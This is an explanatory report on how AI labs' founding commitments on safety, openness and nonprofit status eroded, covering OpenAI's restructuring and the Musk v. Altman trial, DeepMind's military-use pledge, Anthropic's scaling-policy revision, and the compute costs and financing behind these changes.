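# Why the founding commitments of AI labs erode under capital needs and competition

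## What the labs promised and what later changed

A frontier lab is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes Claude. Each made early promises to put safety, openness or the benefit of humanity ahead of profit, and at each lab some of those promises have since been weakened, rewritten or dropped. In this report, a founding commitment is a public promise about purpose, structure or conduct that a lab made at or near its start, or later presented as central to its identity, and erosion is the weakening of such a commitment.

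These promises are hard to separate from money because of how developers make the models. A model is a very large set of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To set those numbers, a computer runs the model on a stretch of text, measures how far its prediction fell from the words that follow, adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. This process, called training, is simple arithmetic at each step, but there are so many steps that developers spread them over thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use are together called compute. Larger models trained on more data have tended to be more capable, so a lab that wants to stay at the frontier keeps needing more compute. Perrigo (2025) observed in *Google DeepMind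 CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* that only a few technology giants possess the infrastructure that human-level AI would require.

### Three legal forms

A nonprofit has no shareholders and cannot offer investors a share of future profits. It may earn money, but it must spend any surplus on its stated purpose. In the United States, it also files a public tax return with the Internal Revenue Service each year, including a statement of its mission.

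An ordinary company can sell shares, and its directors owe duties to its shareholders. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to show how strong those duties are. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, according to Gadinis, refusing it would have violated their duty to shareholders even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum.

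A public benefit corporation also sells shares, but its directors must consider more than the shareholders' return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, lists three things they must weigh: the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The company chooses that benefit itself, and experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure it.

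OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and owed the excess to the nonprofit. In a 2025 recapitalization, it replaced that company with a public benefit corporation. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Google, an ordinary company, has owned DeepMind since 2014.

### The founding commitments

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. Its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). The founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. Donors including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amazon Web Services committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Musk later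 sued over the founding promises in *Musk v. Altman*.

The text of that announcement has since changed slightly. In the original release, which Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced on the day, the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website now ends at "as possible". It is unclear when "safely" was removed, and the change may not matter much. Safety also disappeared from a more formal text, the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the 2024 version had been reduced to one sentence about benefiting all of humanity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connected the loss of "safely" with the company's restructuring into a for-profit business.

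In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a one-page statement of its principles for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but warned that it expected to need substantial resources and to publish less of its research in future for reasons of safety and security. In its most unusual promise, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

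To apply this stop-and-assist clause, someone has to judge that another project shares the right values, takes safety seriously, is ahead of OpenAI and is near success. Only the last condition has an approximate threshold, typically "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI left the remaining details to case-by-case agreements and named nobody to decide when the clause applied. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cites the clause, alongside the cap on shareholders' returns, as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome.

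When Google acquired DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders obtained a commitment from Google that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes, TIME reported. Perrigo describes the same pledge as covering "military or weapons purposes", and the public knows the contract mainly from such press accounts. DeepMind's leaders also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used their work, but the board met only once. It was soon replaced by Google's AI Principles, a company-wide policy from 2018 that was narrower than the 2014 pledge. Google promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms, but it did not rule out selling AI to armed forces.

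Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation, quoted in Willison (2026), commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In later certificates, the company changed this phrase to "for the long term benefit of humanity", which is not clearly weaker. Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to elect a majority of its directors.

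A more specific promise followed on 19 September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was a safety framework, which sets out the safeguards a company will apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic (2023) directed it at catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. The policy matched levels of protection to levels of capability. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

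| Lab | Promise | Later conduct | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Work as a nonprofit, free of any need for financial return (2015) | Added a capped-profit company, then replaced it with a public benefit corporation | 2019 and 2025 |
| OpenAI | Encourage researchers to publish (2015) | Said in its Charter that it expected to publish less | 2018 |
| OpenAI | Stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project close to AGI (2018) | Left the promise out of its new principles | April 2026 |
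| DeepMind (Google) | No military or surveillance use of DeepMind's technology (2014) | Google sold AI services that include it to armed forces | Reported in 2024 |
| Google | No AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates accepted norms (2018) | Removed the pledge from its website | February 2025 |
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities (2023) | Made the pause conditional on rivals' conduct | February 2026 |

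Some commitments have held so far. Anthropic's public-benefit purpose was still in its certificate when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. Earlier that year, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others accepted similar terms, but Anthropic refused. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. A theory of why promises erode also has to account for Anthropic's refusal, given how expensive it was.

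### Four kinds of erosion

A breach is conduct that violates a promise still in force. The closest case in the table is Google's sale of DeepMind's technology to armed forces. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind workers, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter arguing that military contracts went against the lab's mission and Google's AI Principles. Google replied that it complied with the Principles and that its cloud contract with the Israeli government was not directed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The sales appear to conflict more clearly with the 2014 pledge, which banned military use. But Google had reorganised DeepMind in the meantime, and it is unclear from the press accounts whether the pledge was still in force when the sales began.

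An amendment is an open change to a commitment's text. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with a post explaining the reasons for the changes. The provisions it removed included the unconditional promise to pause.

A lab can change what a commitment requires by reinterpreting it, without changing the wording. OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is the same in the 2018 Charter and in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). The Charter says OpenAI would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this. *Our principles* emphasizes supplying the technology. OpenAI wants "truly general AI" to reach as many people as possible, and buying huge amounts of compute while revenue is still relatively small becomes part of the pursuit of "universal prosperity". Both are fair readings of a very loose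 sentence, but they require quite different things of the company, and anyone who checked only the mission statement would miss the change.

A promise can also fall into disuse, when its maker leaves it published but stops citing it or planning around it. Disuse is hard to date and even harder to prove because no one has to announce it. The stop-and-assist clause best fits this description. Altman's five principles of April 2026 do not include it. In the closest passage, Altman anticipates periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, which falls well short of a promise to stop competing. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Yet the Charter remained on OpenAI's website, with the clause intact, after the new principles appeared. By June, OpenAI (2026) was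 describing its work as guided by the five principles.

Anthropic said in the first version of its policy that the framework was "one that will evolve over time". Critics would be wrong to accuse a company of breaking such a policy if it changed the policy openly and under the policy's own revision clause.

People may still have good reason to feel let down. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, presented the pause commitment as perhaps the most notable aspect of its framework. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, frameworks of this type later served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. An employee who took a job because of the pause commitment, or a legislator who treated it as a model, could know that the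 text might change and still be disappointed by how it changed. Also, the more freely a lab can revise a promise, the less anyone can infer from the promise about what the lab will do when keeping it would hurt the lab.

OpenAI's Charter has no revision clause. Altman wrote something like one only in 2026. Under the heading of adaptability, he said that OpenAI would update its positions as it learned more and would "be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". He did not mention the stop-and-assist clause in the same document or explain its absence. Anthropic's rewrite is easier to defend on this point because Anthropic announced it.

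### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for the erosion differ over which promises should fail and when, so the dates and texts offer some way of testing them.

- If the cost of compute is the main cause, promises that obstruct fundraising should go first. Nonprofit status and capped returns would give way around the time a lab needs to make large purchases, while promises that cost little would last.
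- Investors' terms would leave a more specific trace. Changes should accompany or follow particular financing deals and match the conditions in them.
- Where founders' loss of control is to blame, a promise should hold for as long as its authors can appoint and dismiss the people in charge, then weaken after a sale, a merger or a defeat in the boardroom. DeepMind is a useful case because its parent could pay for compute without outside investors.
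- Race dynamics are incentives that lead each lab to move faster than it would choose to if its rivals held back. They should wear down promises of delay and restraint soon after a competitor catches up, often at several labs within a short period.
- Some promises may simply grow costlier to keep. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when made but its maker will prefer to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out. Promises with distant conditions, such as the pause commitment and the stop-and-assist clause, should then look firm for years and fail as those conditions draw near, even without a new investor or rival.
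- A real change of belief should follow evidence that the lab can name. It should also sometimes produce stricter promises, or revisions that cost the lab money.
- Perhaps the founders never meant the pledges to bind. In that case private records from the early years should show reservations, and the promises should give way at the first serious cost, whatever its source.

Compute bills, competition and commercial stakes all grew over the same years, so the timing of a change often fits two or three explanations. The explanations are easiest to tell apart when a lab kept a promise that put it at a serious disadvantage, or dropped one when it stood to make little money by doing so.

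## Whether the founding pledges were meant to bind

How much blame a lab deserves when its founding commitments erode depends on what kind of commitments they were. They may have been obligations that someone could enforce in court. They may have been sincere statements of intent that the founders felt free to revise. Or they may have been promises made to attract staff, donors and goodwill, which the founders never expected to keep once keeping them became expensive.

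These readings predict different evidence. A binding obligation usually leaves a document with named parties and specific terms, or money given on stated conditions. If the founders were sincere, their private messages should match their public statements from the same period, and they should give reasons when they change course. If they mainly wanted a recruiting tool, their private messages should show doubts about the pledge and an interest in how it helped them recruit. The readings can overlap, because founders can believe a pledge while noticing that it helps with hiring, or make it sincerely and repeat it insincerely two years later.

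### Who can enforce what

Nobody can enforce most of these texts directly. A contract needs at least two parties, and a blog post or a charter has only one. No rival agreed to anything in return for OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, so no rival could sue over it. Lawyers can still use such a text as evidence in a lawsuit over something else.

Google's 2014 pledge on military use was closer to an ordinary contract, because Google made it to DeepMind's leaders when it was buying the company. But probably no one would have sued to enforce it, because those leaders then worked for Google, and DeepMind's staff and the public were not parties to the deal.

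Donors have more power if their gift created a charitable trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers explained the rules in January 2026 in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (available on FindLaw), which sent *Musk v. Altman* to trial. In California, a charitable trust requires a donor who intended to create one, property for it to hold, and a charitable purpose. An outright gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for something specific, such as medical research, can.

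The judge relied partly on a 2005 case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The written terms of the gift stated what the money was for and required that it go to another medical school if UCLA failed to meet the conditions. UCLA did not hire a qualified person, and the court let the donor sue. Without such written terms, a donor has little recourse. A legal commentator named Brunson told Fortune (2026) that an unhappy donor can generally only stop giving, unless the charity lied at the time of the gift.

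State attorneys general supervise charities, and until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. Attorneys general are still the main check on OpenAI's nonprofit. Those of California and Delaware reviewed the 2025 recapitalization for over a year and negotiated changes before approving it. OpenAI (2026) pointed out in a court filing of 10 April that California law lets only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general seek to remove a nonprofit's director.

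Attorneys general choose their cases, and they protect a charity's assets and legal purpose rather than every promise its founders made. Their authority over OpenAI's technology also became less direct after OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019 and moved all of the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there.

Under Delaware law, shareholders in a public benefit corporation who hold a minimum stake can sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose. The law gives no such right to the people who are supposed to benefit. This protection is weak because shareholders often have the least reason to complain when a company puts profit first.

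### How wording limits a promise

OpenAI's founders agreed that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit", and they announced that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish. Both are promises to try, so a lab can try for a while, find reasons to stop and still claim to have kept its word. The founding announcement also described OpenAI as a nonprofit without saying how long it would remain one. This was not quite a promise to stay a nonprofit, though people who joined or donated could reasonably have taken it as one.

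A revision clause turns a text such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy into roughly a promise about procedure, in which the company commits to follow the current version and to change it openly before departing from it.

The hedged wording fits best with founders who meant their pledges sincerely but left room to revise them. Founders who only wanted to impress donors would have had little reason to weaken their language, and founders who wanted to bind themselves legally would have written clearer terms. But the hedges were easy to miss beside firmer statements, such as the reference in OpenAI's Charter to a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. A fiduciary duty is among the strictest in law, although courts enforce it for the people it is owed to, and humanity as a whole cannot sue.

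### What Musk claimed

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and left its board in February 2018. He gave it about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, was also a defendant.

Musk began with 26 claims. By April 2026 the court had scheduled four of them for trial against OpenAI: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud (which here depended on a breach of the duties the trust created) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep).

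To win his charitable trust claim, Musk had to show that his gifts came with binding terms. He said the terms required OpenAI to be open source and to remain a nonprofit. To prove fraud, he would have had to show something close to the recruiting-tool reading, because in California a person who makes a promise without intending to keep it can be liable for misrepresentation. When the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, she indicated that the case would depend on whether a charitable trust existed (Fortune, 2025).

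Musk also claimed that he and Altman had made a "founding agreement". According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*, this would be a rare example of individuals making a contract to form a nonprofit. Donors who want to control how a charity uses their money normally sign a gift agreement with the charity. In October 2025, Musk dropped a related claim for breach of an implied contract after the court required him to choose between it and a claim for unjust enrichment.

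### What the founders wrote in private

The early emails mostly support the view that the founders were sincere in 2015. They agreed that someone other than Google should develop AGI, that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and that a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. These private messages closely match the public announcement. Openness is a partial exception, since Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote in a 2016 email that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI.

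By 2017 the founders had come to believe that AGI would need more money than they could raise in donations. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever appeared to favour a for-profit affiliate. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would fund it "as its cash cow", though he insisted that OpenAI remain philanthropic. On 20 September, during a struggle over who would control the organisation, Musk told the others to leave and start something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance.

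Brockman's private notes from these months, which Musk's side called a diary, became the best-known evidence in the case. In September 2017 he called the situation "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked what would "take me to $1B". In November, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (By "b-corp" he meant a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He also thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk, and that converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

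In January 2018 Brockman was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground".

These notes suggest that in late 2017 OpenAI's leaders gave a major donor assurances that one of them did not fully believe. The judge wrote that a reader could take the notes as evidence of an intention to deceive, but at that stage she had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, and she made no finding. The notes are much weaker evidence of the founders' intentions in 2015. They also fit poorly with the idea that the pledge meant nothing to its makers, since Brockman worried both about lying and about taking the nonprofit from Musk.

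The remark about the moral high ground is stronger evidence for the recruiting-tool reading, because Brockman was explaining why nonprofit status was useful, though he could also have believed in it. At trial he revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). What he eventually gained is poor evidence of what he intended at the founding.

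Musk's conduct makes it harder to believe that nonprofit status was a condition of his gifts. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), he testified that he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of the equity. A donor who had insisted on a pure nonprofit would not normally expect equity.

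Altman also sent Musk a draft of the terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither, although he later asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. In Musk's favour, the judge found no evidence that Altman told him about the size of the profit cap, which was above $250 billion, or about the transfer of nearly all of the nonprofit's assets.

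### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI maintained that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy argued in closing that Musk had given his money without conditions and therefore had no charitable trust to enforce, as reported in Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The company also said it had spent his donations "exactly as intended", according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026).

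The paperwork gave this position some support. Musk had made many of his gifts through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at firms such as Fidelity and Vanguard. The donor takes a tax deduction immediately, gives up ownership of the money and can then only advise on which charity should receive it. Musk's agreements described his contributions as unconditional and irrevocable. The judge still allowed him to sue, because he had advised the funds to pay OpenAI and they had done so. She left for trial the question of whether he had attached any terms.

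OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, also argued that OpenAI is still a nonprofit with a mission. This is true in the sense that the nonprofit exists and owns about a quarter of the business. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the arrangement to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* similarly describes a foundation that controls the company in form while the company operates as "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". The two sides disagreed about both the facts of 2017 and whether OpenAI can keep a promise to be a nonprofit by owning part of a for-profit company.

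### The verdict

In January 2026 Musk was seeking more than $100 billion for himself. In April, three weeks before the trial, he asked for the money to go to OpenAI's nonprofit instead. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the 2025 recapitalization, and supervise future product releases and fundraising so that OpenAI honoured its "original charter commitments". This supervision would have given the founding texts legal force, which they had always lacked. OpenAI objected that no court could administer such an order, and that it would displace the attorneys general.

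The court never ruled on that request. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit. Musk had sued in August 2024, so the claim failed if he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged breach before August 2021. He said that the breach was incomplete, or at least hidden from him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 led OpenAI to remove its profit caps. OpenAI replied that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019.

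The verdict form covered breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had assisted the breach. It no longer included fraud. Chakraborty explained in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* that the jurors had to skip every remaining question once they found the first two claims out of time, so they never decided whether anyone had broken a trust. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

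Savitt called the decision substantive, while Molo called it technical and noted that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". Molo is right about the pledges, since the verdict did not decide whether they bound OpenAI. It does imply that Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue by August 2021.

Deadlines for suing make it hard to enforce a promise that erodes gradually. A plaintiff who sues at the first small change may have little harm to show, but one who waits until the harm is obvious may sue too late. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed so gradually that he could not see the full extent of the change until 2023. The jury did not accept that this excused the delay.

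Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. It is unclear whether Musk has filed the appeal, as there appear to be no press reports of a filing or a ruling as of early December 2026. In January, the judge had left Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for a second phase of the case.

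### Whether an unenforceable pledge is empty

OpenAI's pledges changed what people did, even if nobody could enforce them. Musk testified that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that it would continue as a nonprofit, open-source company, and he paid just under $10 million towards its offices after leaving the board.

Other people took the pledges seriously too. In 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had paid to bring researchers together in an open project so that OpenAI could build a closed, for-profit one on top of it. In April 2025, twelve former employees argued in a court brief that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. Some people may also have held back criticism because they trusted the lab's stated purpose, but this is nearly impossible to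 check because there is no record of criticism that nobody made.

People who give money or work because of a promise have a moral claim on whoever made it, even if they have no legal one. That claim is arguably strongest if the pledge was a recruiting tool, since the founders would then have benefited from a belief they knew to be false. Its strength also depends on what each person knew. Musk took part in the 2017 discussions about a for-profit and later received the drafts. A researcher who joined because of the public announcement had much less warning.

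Labs also keep some commitments that outsiders have little power to enforce. Anthropic, for example, gave up military business when it refused the Pentagon's terms. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve any tension between mission and money in favour of money, which is too strong given Anthropic's refusal.

Concern for its reputation can discourage a lab from breaking its word, but not reliably. In 2017 Brockman predicted that OpenAI could not become a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and years later Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman about his notes in front of a jury. The prospect of that fight may have delayed the conversion but did not prevent it.

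Donors and staff have the most influence while the lab still needs them. In September 2017 Musk threatened to withhold his donations, and by the next day Altman had given him a written assurance. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, about 26 times as much as Musk gave in total, and from then on OpenAI depended far less on its early donors.

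## How the cost of compute forces labs to seek outside money

OpenAI's leaders turned from donors to investors because they expected better models to need larger training runs, which would come to cost more than donors could give. The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic support most of this argument. Its weakest part is the often unstated assumption that a lab has to stay at the frontier.

### Why better models cost more

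In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Dario Amodei and colleagues, several of whom founded Anthropic the following year, measured how a language model's prediction error falls as developers use more compute to train it. The error was proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, provided that the model and its training data grew in step. Ten times as much compute therefore reduces the error by about 11%, and each further 11% reduction requires another tenfold increase. Each reduction costs ten times as much as the last, but labs kept paying because small reductions in error often brought large gains in what a model could do.

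According to *Trends in AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has also risen by about 49% a year since 2023, so costs have grown more slowly than compute, at 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run would cost about 150 times as much after four years. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) had estimated that costs were growing 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The increase in compute has come in jumps. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI used roughly 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT, the models behind ChatGPT, until GPT-5 broke the pattern.

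The final training run accounts for only part of a lab's compute costs. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Labs also need compute to answer customers' requests, and Anthropic told investors that its customers consistently wanted more compute than it could supply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion to build and equip.

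### How OpenAI outgrew its donors

OpenAI's donors gave much less than the $1 billion they had pledged. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a post from March 2024, OpenAI put the total at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. That was enough at first. In 2017, OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, according to its tax filing.

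In the same post, OpenAI said its leaders began calculating in early 2017 how much compute AGI might require, and concluded that it would cost billions of dollars a year. OpenAI published this account in reply to an earlier lawsuit by Musk, which he later withdrew, so it had an interest in making the for-profit company look unavoidable. But Musk had reached much the same view. In December 2018, after leaving the board, he emailed OpenAI's leaders that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

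OpenAI's leaders gave up its pure nonprofit status because of costs they expected, before anyone could be sure of them. They added the capped-profit company about three years before OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, which is nearly as much as all of OpenAI's donors had given.

If anything, the forecast was too low. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the $1 billion pledged in 2015 would last about a week, and the money donors actually gave about a day.

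### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published detailed accounts for the first time on 26 October 2026, in the prospectus for its share sale, and amended them twice in the next few weeks. The revenue figures below for 2023 to mid-2026 are from Parekh's collection in *AI* (2026). The 2023 compute figure is from Epoch AI, and the next two compute figures are from *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The third-quarter figures are from *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

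| Period | Revenue | Spending on compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $10.56 |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | about $7.4 billion | $1.60 |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $0.55 |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

In 2023 investors paid for nearly everything Anthropic did. By the second quarter of 2026 its customers were paying enough to give it an operating profit of $974 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company then made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought at high prices under short-term deals and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The net loss for the first nine months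 of the year was $104 billion, but *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) traces $94 billion of it to a non-cash accounting adjustment on financing agreements.

Anthropic needed money for the compute it had promised to buy later. It evidently did not need new investors to pay its current bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, pointed out that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its operations also brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year.

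Early reports of those promises differed by almost a factor of two because they covered different commitments. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion in future leases of compute and infrastructure, while Mowshowitz put all commitments at roughly $800 billion. The larger figure also includes purchase commitments, which are promises to buy a minimum amount of cloud services or other goods.

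Global Data Center Hub's breakdown can reconcile the two. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic had $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started and $265.6 billion of purchase commitments, a total of $587 billion. New and amended agreements after that date added about $245 billion, bringing the total to about $832 billion. Some of these measures overlap, so the true total was probably lower and close to Mowshowitz's figure. Leases signed after June may also explain why $417 billion is higher than the $321.4 billion of leases reported for June.

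Anthropic then published its own total, $895.4 billion, on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or came with a right to terminate. But *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) found that 70% of the value of seven large contracts was non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity.

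The timing of Anthropic's compute payments matters more than their total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, which Anthropic could pay from its cash. But the payments reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year, while Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. It therefore has to keep growing quickly or raise more money. Anthropic acknowledged the need for growth in its prospectus, writing that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, noted that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

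At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that a lab has to order compute years before it knows how much customers will want. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, a level of demand that it expects to exceed about nine times in ten. Even this fairly cautious plan commits the company to very large purchases.

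### What each source of money asks in return

| Source | Example | What it asks in return |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Musk's $38 million for OpenAI | No financial return, but loyalty to the stated purpose and sometimes a say in how the lab is run |
| A parent company | Google's purchase of DeepMind | Ownership, and with it the final decision on how to use the technology |
| Cloud providers | Amazon's investments in Anthropic | A rise in the value of their shares, and large purchases of their own services |
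| Sovereign funds | The state investment funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, which own shares in Anthropic | A financial return, and possibly goodwill or influence for their governments |
| Lenders | $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic leases | Fixed payments, with the equipment as security |
| Public markets | Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 | Growth, and regular disclosure of results |

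Donors ask for the least money back, but they can give far less than cloud providers, which also recover part of their investment as sales. In April 2026, Amazon committed to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic, according to InterCapital. By November, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, according to the amended prospectus cited in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

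A lab that investors want badly enough can evidently sell them very large stakes without giving up formal control. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), put the base offering at about $81 billion. Anthropic's founders arranged to hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters after the sale. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its non-voting shares belong mainly to business partners.

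Lenders have also become important. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which a company set up for the purpose borrows from investment funds, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the funds. The chips secure the debt, and if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a chip company that profits from the arrangement, covers part of the loss on $30 billion of it. The funds accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports, but wanted 8.5% on a further $4.5 billion that has no such support and is repaid last.

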